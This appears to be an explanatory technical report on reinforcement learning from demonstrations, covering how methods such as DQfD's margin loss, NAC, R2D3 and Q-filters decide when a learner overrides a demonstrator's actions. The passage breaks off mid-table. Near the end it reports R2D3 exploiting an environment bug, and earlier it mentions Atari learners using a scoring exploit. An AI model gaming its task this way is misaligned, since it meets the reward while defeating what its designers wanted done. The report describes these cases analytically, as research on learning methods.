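# Overriding demonstrator actions with the learner's own value estimates

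## How a learner comes to disagree with its demonstrator

Reinforcement learning from demonstrations trains a machine, usually a robot or a game-playing program, using recordings of a task and a numerical reward for doing the task well. The recordings come from a demonstrator, which may be a person or another program. They greatly reduce the trial and error the learner needs, but they also contain the demonstrator's mistakes, which a learner that only copies will repeat. Many methods therefore let the learner override a recorded action when it rates another action higher. Whether an override is a good idea depends largely on how the learner arrived at its ratings.

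*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case, in which a simulated robot arm had to stack blocks. The arm received fifty commands a second, each setting the gripper's target position and the distance between its two fingers. Working in virtual reality, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of a six-block tower. They discarded more than half of the attempts because the tower fell when the operator let go of a block, and even in the ones they kept, the operator occasionally dropped something. In the strictest version of the task, the reward was 1 when every block was within five centimetres of its target and 0 otherwise, so a tower with one block missing earned nothing.

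A learner trained on reward alone, without demonstrations, had a success rate of 0% even on a two-block tower, because random movements of the arm almost never pick up a block.

### Rewards, values and the critic

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard vocabulary. A state $s$ is the situation the learner faces, here the positions of the blocks and gripper. An action $a$ is one command to the arm. After each action the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

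Later rewards count for less because a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. Nair and colleagues used 0.98, which makes a reward one second away (fifty commands) worth about 36% of an immediate one, and a reward two seconds away about 13%. Speed therefore matters even when nobody has asked for it, and an operator who hesitates over a block gets a lower discounted return than one who doesn't.

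The Q-value of an action is the discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the average of the Q-values of the actions the policy might choose there. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus this average, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$. A positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

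The learner has to estimate its Q-values, and in the robotics work it usually does so with a neural network called the critic. A second network, the actor, is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions with high Q-values according to the critic. Methods that use both networks are called actor-critic methods.

One could train the critic by waiting for each attempt to end and adding up the reward that actually arrived. That gives unbiased estimates, but noisy ones, and the learner must sit through the whole attempt first. Temporal-difference learning takes a shortcut. After a single step it moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

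$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

which is the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate of what comes next. Training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is bootstrapping. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, the method accepts some bias in return for less noise. Bootstrapping is also how a single reward at the end of a task reaches the actions that led up to it: the final placement of a block acquires a high value, then the movement just before it, then the grasp. A mistaken value can spread backwards by the same route.

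Most of these learners also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps $(s,a,r,s')$ from which each training update draws a random batch. The target above does not depend on whether the current policy, an older version of it, or a person chose the action $a$. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy, and the property allows them to train on human recordings together with the learner's own experience.

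### Cloning and its ceiling

Behavior cloning ignores the reward altogether. It treats the recordings as worked examples, state in and action out, and adjusts the policy until its outputs match the demonstrator's. For continuous commands like those of the arm the usual loss is a squared distance, summed over the recorded steps:

$$L_{BC}=\sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i)-a_i \rVert^2$$

Behavior cloning is attractive where good behavior is hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But the loss is lowest for a policy that does what the demonstrator did, even when the demonstrator dropped a block. The loss has no term for the outcome of the task, so training cannot optimize for doing better than the demonstrator. A clone might do slightly better by luck, since a least-squares fit averages away some of an operator's tremor,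 but it has no way to search for a quicker grasp.

In practice, clones tend to perform worse than their demonstrators. A small error takes the robot into a state that the recordings never covered, where it has no example to follow, so the next error is likely to be larger. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) treats it as a known weakness of cloning. On the stacking task, Nair and colleagues searched widely over network sizes and learning rates for the best clone they could find. It built a two-block tower 65% of the time and a three-block tower 1% of the time. Their own method, which combines the recordings with reward, succeeded 99% of the time on both.

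Cloning first and learning from reward afterwards does not reliably help. When Nair and colleagues tried it, the critic was still untrained, so its meaningless ratings ruined the pretrained actor in the first round of training, and the result was no better than the clone. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) identifies another obstacle. A clone does not take actions that it has not seen the demonstrator take, so a later stage that learns from the clone's own attempts may never encounter the better action.

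Adding the cloning loss to the reward objective throughout training still limits how far the actor can surpass the demonstrator, though less strictly than cloning alone. Nair and colleagues point out that the loss keeps pulling the actor towards the demonstrator, however good the actor has become.

### Demonstrations as ordinary experience

The simplest combination keeps the demonstrations but drops the imitation loss. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) introduced DDPGfD ("DDPG from demonstrations"), which builds on DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard off-policy actor-critic algorithm. DDPGfD loads human demonstrations into the replay buffer before training begins and never deletes them. The actor learns only to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so the demonstrations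 influence it indirectly, by helping the critic learn where the reward is.

The four tasks were inserting a peg into a hole, a drive into a computer chassis, a springy plastic clip into its housing and a cable into a socket. For each task, a person guided a robot arm by the wrist through 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each, which took about 10 to 15 minutes of robot time in all. The sparse reward was 10 for reaching the goal position and zero before that, so each recording held exactly one rewarded step. Vecerik and colleagues made several changes to DDPG to help it learn from this one step.

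Two of them deal with how fast the reward spreads. The buffer does not draw its contents evenly. The chance of drawing step $i$ is proportional to $p_i^{0.3}$, with the priority

$$p_i=\delta_i^2+\lambda_3\lvert\nabla_a Q(s_i,a_i)\rvert^2+\epsilon+\epsilon_D$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target when the step was last sampled, and the second term reflects how strongly the critic would push the actor at that step. The constant $\epsilon$ gives every step some chance of being sampled, and $\epsilon_D$ is a bonus for demonstrated steps only. The learner therefore samples steps more often when the critic predicts them badly, and samples demonstrations more often than it would without the bonus. The critic also trains on targets that sum several steps of real reward before adding an estimate, which carries the final reward of 10 further back through the recording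 in a single update.

The learner usually finished the insertion in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrators. Supervised imitation of the same recordings did poorly on every task. On the clip task, one demonstration was enough. The drive insertion is perhaps the most informative of the four tasks, because DDPGfD still beat plain DDPG even though the demonstrations were relatively poor.

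*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) criticises DDPGfD for lacking a mechanism to handle suboptimal demonstrations. This is true in the sense that the algorithm has no explicit check on whether to follow a recorded action. But the drive result suggests that a critic can sometimes separate good recorded actions from bad ones without such a check, at least on tasks that take about 25 steps.

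The cloning loss matters more on longer tasks. Nair and colleagues ran their stacking system with the demonstrations in the buffer but the cloning loss switched off. With three blocks, it learned about half as fast. With four, it never succeeded, even under a more generous scheme that rewarded each block in place. The policy learned to add one block and then stop, since reaching for the tower again might knock over a block that was already earning reward. They ran only two random seeds at that length, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the failure makes sense because the actor's only incentive to continue came from the critic, which had learned from the demonstrations that higher towers were worth more.

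### The comparison and its four outcomes

In that stalled tower the learner had a recorded action in front of it (pick up the next block) and preferred its own (wait). Most of the methods that came later turn this preference into an explicit test. For a recorded state $s$ with demonstrated action $a_d$, the critic rates both candidates, and the question is whether

$$Q(s,a_d) > Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)$$

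A demonstrated action is worth imitating if the learner estimates its value to be higher than that of the action it would choose itself. Otherwise, the learner has grounds to choose a different action. Some methods use this comparison as a strict yes-or-no test, while others weight imitation by the size of the gap. DDPGfD does not make the comparison explicitly, but its actor is still trained to choose actions with higher value estimates.

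Suppose the operator always lifts a block well clear of the tower before moving it across, while the learner's policy has drifted to a lower and quicker path. The critic gives the high lift 0.70 and the low path 0.74, so the learner overrides the operator. The override is right only if the low path is actually better, which the critic's estimates may or may not reflect.

| | The learner's action is in fact better | The demonstrated action is in fact better |
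|---|---|---|
| **The learner departs from the demonstration** | Justified override: the low path saves time and the tower stands | Wrongful override: the low path clips the tower |
| **The learner copies the demonstration** | Wrongful imitation: it keeps a slow lift that it did not need | Justified imitation: it keeps the lift that protects the tower |

"Better" in the table means better for the task people want done, which does not always mean earning more reward. The algorithm has only its estimates, so it cannot determine which column applies.

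Wrongful imitation is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. How much it hurts performance depends on how much room the demonstrator left for improvement, and *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a demonstrator might leave some. Noisy or inconsistent demonstrators mix good actions with bad ones, and the learner has to sort them. Competent demonstrators working under constraints may never show the best action, so to outperform them the learner has to go beyond the recorded actions. Overriding the demonstrator is riskier in the second case because the critic is rating actions for which the demonstrations offer no evidence.

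The learner can also disagree with the demonstrator when its value estimates are exact, because a Q-value assumes that the learner's own policy takes over after the action. If that policy usually knocks the tower down when placing the fourth block, an exact critic could rate waiting above reaching for the block, even though reaching is an excellent move for someone who can place it. Better skill would remove the problem, but a learner that always waits gets little practice at placing the block.

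An override is a change in a training loss, and usually no demonstrator is present when it happens. Nair and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that no expert has to be present during training, and in the block-stacking experiments of Zhu and colleagues the demonstrators were themselves trained policies, with a perfect success rate. At each update, the stacking system drew 128 recorded steps alongside 1,024 from its main replay buffer. An override meant that for some of those 128 steps the pull towards the recorded action vanished, or the critic's pull away from it was stronger. It could be undone a few updates later, once the critic's estimate had changed. In interactive imitation learning, which Welte and Rayyes survey, a person instead watches the robot run and corrects it on the spot, and the policy adjusts to the corrections.

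With a recording there is no one to object when the comparison comes out wrong. Leaving aside the learner's own lack of skill, it can mislead in three ways:

- The critic's estimates may be noisy or biased, whether through overestimation (picking the highest of several noisy guesses tends to pick one that is too high) or through extrapolation error on actions that the data does not contain.
- The demonstrator may have acted on information that the learner lacks, like the driver in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) who responds to the tail light of the car in front, which the imitating system cannot see.
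- The reward may omit something that the demonstrator was respecting, such as gentleness in the insertion tasks of Vecerik and colleagues, where the sparse reward paid only for reaching the goal and a separate controller had to limit the force on the real robot.

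## The large-margin loss in deep Q-learning from demonstrations

Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) builds a preference for the demonstrator's action into its value estimates. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues developed it for Atari video games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). An Atari player has at most 18 actions, so DQfD needs no separate actor. One network takes the screen as input and outputs a Q-value for every action, and the learner plays the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random move. The learner overrides a demonstrated action whenever another action has a higher Q-value in that state.

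### From recordings to play

Hester and colleagues had a human play each of 42 games three to twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. They also rescaled the rewards. Earlier Atari learners clipped every reward to 1, so in the game Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points counted the same as one worth 10, although a human player would notice the difference. DQfD replaces each reward $r$ with $\mathrm{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$. If the logarithm is natural, 10 points become about 2.4 and 25,000 points about 10.1.

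Training starts with 750,000 updates on the recordings alone, before the learner has played at all. Each update takes a small batch of recorded steps and reduces a sum of four terms, shown here with the weights that Hester and colleagues chose:

$$J=J_{DQ}+J_n+J_E+10^{-5}\,J_{L2}$$

- $J_{DQ}$ is the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and a one-step bootstrapped target. The current network picks the best next action and an older copy of the network supplies that action's value, an arrangement called double Q-learning that reduces overestimation.
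- $J_n$ does the same with ten steps of recorded reward before the estimate.
- $J_E$ is the large-margin loss, the only one of the four that favors the demonstrator.
- $J_{L2}$ penalizes large network weights, so that the network does not simply memorize a small dataset.

After this pre-training, the learner starts to play and adds its own steps to the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the learner's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to demonstrated steps, while the other three losses apply to all steps.

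The buffer samples by priority much as in DDPGfD, the robot-insertion system. It adds a priority bonus of 1.0 to demonstrated steps and 0.001 to the learner's own, then raises priorities to the power of 0.4. Among steps that the network already predicts perfectly, a demonstrated one is therefore about 16 times as likely to be sampled. A correction scales down the updates from steps that the buffer samples too often, partially at first and fully by the end of training. In the hardest games, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, the learner sampled demonstrations more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues attribute this to the learner reaching new screens, where the demonstrations became useful again.

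### Values with no data behind them

Q-learning by itself does badly on recordings. The target for each step includes the highest Q-value in the next state, taken over all 18 actions, but the recording shows what happened after only one of them. For the other 17, the network's outputs depend on its initial weights and its other training. Suppose the demonstrated action in the next state is worth 3.0 and the network gives an untried action 5.0. The target then contains 5.0, so the value of the current step rises towards it, and the value of the step before that follows. The recordings can't correct the 5.0 because the demonstrator never took that action. Such values are a case of extrapolation error, and Hester and colleagues call them ungrounded.

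Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, describe a related difficulty that would remain even if no value estimate grew out of control. A network trained on recordings of good play learns that the recorded states lead to high rewards. The recordings contain no examples of alternative actions, so they do not show whether the demonstrator's action was responsible or whether any action would have done as well. The network may therefore rate all 18 actions highly, and nothing in the data would make it rank the demonstrated one first.

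The large-margin loss, which Hester and colleagues took from work by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, supplies that missing contrast:

$$J_E(Q)=\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a)+l(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrated action, and $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero when the demonstrated action's value exceeds every other action's value by at least 0.8. If the demonstrated action has a value of 3.0 and the next best has 2.5, the gap is 0.3 too small and the loss is 0.3. A gradient step on this loss then raises the first value and lowers the second, and the gradient is the same size whether the shortfall is 0.3 or 30. The loss does not depend on the recorded reward.

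During pre-training, the learner has no experience of trying the other actions to counteract the margin loss, which lowers their values until they are 0.8 below that of the demonstrated action. The learner therefore begins play by imitating the demonstrator. The Q-learning losses are still necessary because the margin loss alone would rank the actions within each state without relating one state's values to those of the next state, and later learning from reward depends on that relation.

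Hester and colleagues tested the parts of DQfD separately on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered the early scores nearly as much. They also compared DQfD with three earlier methods. One only fills the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start, another mixes demonstrations into every batch, and the third, ADET, adds an imitation loss that uses cross-entropy (the usual loss for training classifiers) instead of a margin. DQfD did better than all three on both games, and the two methods with an imitation loss, DQfD and ADET, did much better than the two without.

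In both games, the human was far better than a learner trained on reward alone. Hester and colleagues did not report the same ablation for a game like Breakout, where the best human episode scored 79 points and the learner without demonstrations averaged 275. The ablations support using the margin loss to get started when the demonstrator is worth copying, but they don't show how much it might hold the learner back later.

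### How large a lead the rival needs

Once play begins, the learner tries other actions, and the reward losses start to move its value estimates for those actions towards what they actually earn. The margin loss keeps raising the value of the demonstrator's action relative to the others, so whether the learner overrides the demonstrator depends on the balance between the two. Hester and colleagues do not calculate that balance. The calculation that follows is original to this report and much simplified.

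Take a single state with two actions, the demonstrated action $E$ and a rival $b$. Store their Q-values in a table instead of a network, and suppose that the reward data supports fixed targets $y_E$ and $y_b$. The learner then minimizes

$$w_E\,(Q_E-y_E)^2+w_b\,(Q_b-y_b)^2+k\,\max\big(0,\;0.8+Q_b-Q_E\big)$$

where $w_E$ and $w_b$ are the weights of the reward data for each action and $k$ is the weight of the margin loss. While the margin term is active, setting the derivatives to zero gives

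$$Q_b=y_b-\frac{k}{2w_b},\qquad Q_E=y_E+\frac{k}{2w_E}$$

The margin term lowers the rival and raises the demonstrated action by fixed amounts. The rival comes out on top only if its true lead is larger than both shifts together:

$$y_b-y_E>\frac{k}{2w_b}+\frac{k}{2w_E}$$

When all three weights are 1, the rival action needs a true lead of more than 1. The next table shows the outcome for a demonstrated action with a true value of 3.0.

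| True value of the rival | Learned value of the demonstrated action | Learned value of the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Justified imitation, with no distortion |
| 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | A tie becomes a clear lead for the demonstrator |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Wrongful imitation |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Justified override |

The threshold for overriding the demonstrator depends on the weight $k$, not on the margin of 0.8. The margin determines how far the demonstrated action's value exceeds the others when that action easily ranks first. Halving the weight would therefore make this learner override its demonstrator more readily, but halving the margin would not.

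An action that earns an extra 100 points immediately gains about 4.6 on DQfD's compressed reward scale, well over the lead of 1 it needs to override the demonstrator's action. Collecting the same 100 points ten actions sooner gains at most 0.44, given DQfD's discount factor of 0.99. The loss therefore allows overrides that find a new source of points but tends to block those that only save time. The margin also protects the demonstrator's action when another action appears better only because its value is overestimated by less than 1.

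The weights are unlikely to be equal in practice. If the demonstrated step counts ten times as much as the learner's own trials of the rival, both $w_E$ and $k$ are 10 while $w_b$ is 1, and the threshold rises to 5.5. The learner makes a random move only 1% of the time and picks from 18 actions, so it tries a particular lower-rated action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. The margin loss therefore reduces the evidence that could overturn it. With enough trials of both actions, however, the reward data outweighs the margin term and the threshold shrinks towards zero.

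A real network differs from this table in several ways. It shares its weights across states and actions, so experience on one screen changes the values on similar screens, and the learner can come to prefer a rival it has never tried in that exact position. The targets also change, because a demonstrated value raised by the margin loss becomes part of the target for the step before it. And with 18 actions, the loss pushes down only the highest rival at any moment. The number 1 is therefore a rough estimate of the handicap under equal weights, and the formula is a guide to what makes it larger.

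### Whether DQfD can improve on its demonstrator

Nair and colleagues, whose stacking system uses a different imitation loss, wrote that DQfD's margin loss "can make improving upon the demonstrator policy impossible." Gao and colleagues found an example of this in a small grid-world experiment. A player walks to a goal along one of two paths, and falling into the water ends the game. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The demonstrations show only the longer path. After learning from them, DQfD practised in the grid world but never switched to the shorter path.

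The two-action calculation predicts this result. Gao and colleagues used a table of Q-values for this experiment and list a discount factor of 0.99. With a maximum reward of 1, a path ten steps shorter is worth at most about 0.1 more, and no path could be worth over 1 more than another. Under equal weights, the learner would therefore stay on the demonstrated path however long it practised.

On Atari, where rewards are larger, Hester and colleagues report that DQfD learned to beat the best demonstration in 14 of 42 games. Their table of scores supports only 13, because in the fourteenth game, Amidar, DQfD averaged 2,325 points and the best human episode scored 2,341. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) also count 13 in *Observe and Look Further*. Either count shows that the margin loss does not always prevent the learner from improving on the demonstrations.

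It is less clear that the demonstrations helped the learner surpass the demonstrator. A learner trained on reward alone beat the best human episode in 12 games, including 11 of the 13 where DQfD did. The other two of DQfD's 13 were Hero and James Bond. One of the 11 shared games is Road Runner, where learners use a scoring exploit.

| Game | Best human episode | DQfD | Learner without demonstrations | Imitation only |
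|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| James Bond | 650 | 2,095 | 640 | 262 |
| Breakout | 79 | 308 | 275 | 4 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |

Video Pinball is the only game where the learner without demonstrations beat the human and DQfD did not. DQfD scored less than a fifth as much as that learner. A penalty for departing from the demonstrator's actions would produce this pattern, but the two learners also differ in pre-training and in the penalty on network weights, so the margin loss may not be the whole cause. The learner without demonstrations had the higher final score in 22 of the 42 games, though some of those differences are tiny and each score is an average of only four training runs.

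DQfD learned faster than the learner without demonstrations, doing better over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games. The learner without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up, and in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it never came close because it almost never found a reward to learn from.

A high total score is also weak evidence of overrides. The margin loss acts only on states in the recordings. A learner can copy the demonstrator in those states, then survive longer, reach states the human never saw, and score much higher without overriding any recorded action. The Atari results cannot distinguish this learner from one that found better moves in the recorded states. The grid world can distinguish them because its two paths split at a state the demonstrator visited, and the learner followed the demonstration there.

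Later experiments mostly support the claim that the loss slows improvement after a fast start. In *Pretrain Soft Q-Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) ran DQfD on four Atari games with recordings from a trained program. DQfD learned very quickly during pre-training but gained less afterwards than their method. However, the recordings held only states and actions, and DQfD was designed to use recorded rewards as well.

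In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues kept DQfD's losses but gradually removed the demonstrations from the training batches. On a simulated moon-landing task with good demonstrations, the large gains came only after the learner had stopped using them. One would expect this if the margin loss was holding the learner back, but removing a demonstration removes its reward data as well as its margin term.

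### Lowering unseen actions without an imitation loss

Gao and colleagues argue that the contrast between demonstrated and undemonstrated actions can come from the reward. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), has no imitation loss. It derives both a state value and a policy from the same Q-values:

$$V_Q(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big),\qquad \pi_Q(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V_Q(s))/\alpha\big)$$

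The first formula is a smoothed maximum over the actions. The second turns Q-values into probabilities, with higher-rated actions more likely. The constant $\alpha$ (0.1 in the experiments) controls how strongly the policy favors the highest-rated action.

In ordinary Q-learning, a recorded step that turns out better than expected raises the value of the recorded action and has no direct effect on the others. NAC's update raises that action's value relative to $V_Q(s)$, and this has the side effect of lowering the rest. If $e$ is the amount by which the target exceeds the current estimate, then in a simple table the changes are proportional to

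$$\Delta Q(s,a)\propto\big(1-\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big)\,e,\qquad \Delta Q(s,a')\propto-\pi_Q(a'\mid s)\,e$$

Suppose the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.4 and two rivals probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. If the outcome is better than expected by 1, the update raises the recorded action's value by 0.6 and lowers the rivals' values by 0.5 and 0.1, so the more probable rival falls the most. A separate loss keeps the overall level of the values in line with the rewards.

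If the recorded step ends in a crash, $e$ is negative, so the recorded action loses value and the other actions gain value. The margin loss instead raises the demonstrated action's value at every recorded step where its lead is too small, including steps that end in a crash. NAC's adjustment also shrinks as the estimate becomes accurate, so it doesn't put other actions at a permanent disadvantage.

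In the grid world, NAC also learned the longer path at first, because the demonstrations showed no other, and then found the shorter one from its own experience. But NAC and DQfD differ in more than their losses. According to the published algorithm, NAC samples the demonstrations only in its first phase and then trains on its own experience, whereas DQfD keeps the demonstrations throughout training. This difference may partly explain why NAC could leave the demonstrated path.

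The main tests used Torcs, a car-racing simulator, where the learner chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration five times a second. The reward favored speed along the lane and penalized damage. To make imperfect demonstrations, Gao and colleagues took a trained driver and replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of its actions with the action it rated lowest. They made the replacements while the car was moving, so each mistake also affected the situations that followed. The mistakes greatly reduced the performance of behavior cloning and had a smaller effect on DQfD. NAC did better than both at every level of corruption.

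Gao and colleagues present these results as graphs without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The corruption also suits a method that relies on reward. A driver's worst-rated action often leads quickly to a penalty, which clearly signals to the learner that the demonstration was wrong, whereas a human's mistakes are usually milder and take longer to show.

Gao and colleagues also tested NAC on human demonstrations. Three non-expert players drove for three hours each and produced about 150,000 steps. DQfD was ahead at first, but NAC soon overtook it. Gao and colleagues suspect that the margin loss became harmful because the human driving was suboptimal. With only 10,000 steps from a trained driver, or about half an hour of demonstration, NAC did no better than the methods that imitate. A learner needs a fair amount of data before it can use reward to judge which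 recorded actions to trust.

Skrynnik and colleagues later obtained similar results for NAC and DQfD on Torcs, using a different expert driver and numerical readings from the car instead of images.

### What later systems kept

Ape-X DQfD, the Atari system of Pohlen and colleagues, keeps the margin loss but applies it only to the highest-scoring human episode for each game. The other episodes still supply reward data. This selection is crude because it selects whole episodes, so the loss still favors any bad moves in a good game. But it no longer favors the demonstrator's actions in the weakest episodes. Pohlen and colleagues also dropped pre-training. Their learner trains from the start on batches made up of 75% its own experience, generated by 128 copies of the player, and 25% demonstrations.

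Ape-X DQfD matched or beat the best human episode in 32 of 42 games, and a version with a deeper network did so in 34, compared with 13 for DQfD. Most of that gain has little to do with demonstrations, because Ape-X DQN, an earlier large-scale system that uses none, reached 31. Ape-X DQN did at least as well as Ape-X DQfD in 28 games, and the reverse was true in 15. The demonstrations helped in games where rewards are hard to find. The deeper version was the first deep reinforcement learning system to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and it scored 3,997 points on Pitfall, where the best human episode scored 47,821.

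Pohlen and colleagues measure value errors in Ape-X DQfD with a Huber loss, which may make overrides harder. This loss behaves like a squared error for small errors but grows only linearly once the error exceeds 1. In the two-action table, this limits the size of the gradient from the reward data. If the rival's data has less weight than the margin term, the rival cannot win however large its true lead, and Nair and colleagues' remark becomes literally correct for that state. Restricting the margin loss to one episode limits the number of states where this can happen.

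*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) goes further with R2D3, whose objective it describes as double Q-learning with five-step targets and no imitation term. R2D3 keeps the demonstrations in their own replay buffer, and a setting called the demo ratio determines what share of each training batch comes from them. The best ratio was very small but not zero on a wide variety of tasks.

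The eight tasks take place in a simulated first-person 3D world with 46 possible actions. In one of them, the player must find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and collect an apple in the next room. Shapes, colors and positions change every time, so replaying recorded actions would fail. R2D3 solved several tasks on which other methods never succeeded in tens of billions of steps, and it did far better than behavior cloning on the same demonstrations.

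R2D3 can do without a margin loss because it plays from the start, with 256 copies of the player making random moves at different rates. If the network overrates an untried action, one of the copies will probably try it and the estimated value will fall. The demonstrations then mostly steer exploration towards reward, and little in the objective makes the learner reach it the way the demonstrators did. In one task, R2D3 exploited a bug in the environment, although every demonstrator had completed the task as intended. Gulcehre and colleagues count this in R2D3's favor, as a strategy that the demonstrators were not aware of. The override was justified if the task's designers only wanted the agent to get the apple, but not if they wanted it to solve the puzzle.

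A strong pull towards the demonstrator is sometimes desirable. In *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations*, Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023) trained simulated football players on tracking data from professionals. They wanted the players to score well but also move like real ones, so that the simulation could help analyze real decisions. They kept DQfD's two training phases and its permanent store of demonstrations, but replaced the margin loss with a cross-entropy loss on the Q-values. The cross-entropy loss has no cut-off at 0.8, so it keeps pushing the demonstrated action further ahead, though more weakly as its lead grows.

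## Q-filters: imitating only where the critic prefers the demonstrated action

DQfD's margin loss applies to every recorded step, so the learner switches to another action only when it estimates that action's value to be considerably higher. The Q-filter, which Nair and colleagues introduced for their block-stacking arm, drops the imitation loss on a demonstrated action whenever the critic rates the actor's own action at least as high.

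### The filter step by step

The arm's commands are continuous, so the learner can't rate every possible action as an Atari player can, and it compares only the recorded action with the actor's own. Each training update has five steps:

1. Draw a batch from the main replay buffer and 128 steps from a separate buffer of demonstrations.
2. Train the critic on all of them.
3. For each recorded state $s_i$, compute the actor's action $\pi(s_i)$ and query the critic on both that action and the demonstrated action $a_i$.
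4. Keep the cloning loss where the demonstrated action scores higher, and set it to zero elsewhere.
5. Adjust the actor to raise the critic's ratings of its actions and to lower the remaining cloning loss.

In symbols, the filtered loss and the change to the actor's parameters $\theta$ are

$$L_{BC}=\sum_{i=1}^{128}\lVert \pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

$$\Delta\theta\propto\lambda_1\nabla_\theta J-\lambda_2\nabla_\theta L_{BC}$$

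The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. $J$ is the average value the critic assigns to the actor's actions, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two parts.

The table shows one pass over three recorded states. The numbers are invented, and the gripper's commanded height represents the whole command.

| Recorded state | Demonstrated action | Actor's action | Q of demonstrated action | Q of actor's action | Cloning loss after the filter |
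|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a block | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Lifting it clear of the tower | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Lowering it into place | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Without the filter, the lift would add 0.09 and the total would be 0.26 instead of 0.17. In the two states that pass, the pull towards the demonstrator is proportional to the distance between the two actions and doesn't depend on how much higher the critic values the demonstrated action. The third state passes by only 0.01, so a small error in the critic could reverse the result.

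The cloning loss no longer trains the actor to imitate the lift, but the lift still trains the critic. Suppose the critic values the next state at 0.75. With no reward yet and a discount factor of 0.98, the target for the lift is 0.735, so its estimated value rises from 0.70 towards that. As the learner practises the low path, it clips the tower a few times, and the estimated value of that path falls from 0.74 to 0.60. When the buffer next draws this step, the lift has the higher value and the cloning loss applies again. The filter keeps no record of earlier comparisons, so it overrides the demonstration only while the critic values the learner's action more highly. Early in training, when the critic's estimates are uninformative, the filter discards demonstrations more or less at random.

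Nair and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.001 and $\lambda_2$ to 1/128, which gives the average cloning gradient a thousand times the weight of the average gradient from the critic. This ratio doesn't decide the outcome by itself, because the critic's gradient can be large. It does suggest that a recorded action strongly influences the actor as long as the action passes the filter, and that the filter is a large part of what lets the actor move away from that action.

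### The original experiments

Nair and colleagues first tried the method on three simpler tasks, which were pushing a block, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a block to a point in the air. Their reinforcement learners all used Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which stores a second copy of each attempt with the object's final position as the goal. HER makes even failed demonstrations useful. Only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations succeeded, yet the learner given them needed half as many steps as HER alone. The learner with demonstrations needed a quarter as many steps as HER alone for pushing, and HER alone never succeeded at lifting.

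The stacking results are in the next table. "Resets" means that some training episodes started from a state in the middle of a demonstration, which is possible in simulation. With the sparse reward, the learner is rewarded only for a complete tower, while with the stepwise reward it is rewarded for each block in place.

| Task | Filtered cloning and reward | The same, with resets | Cloning only | Reward only (HER) |
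|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
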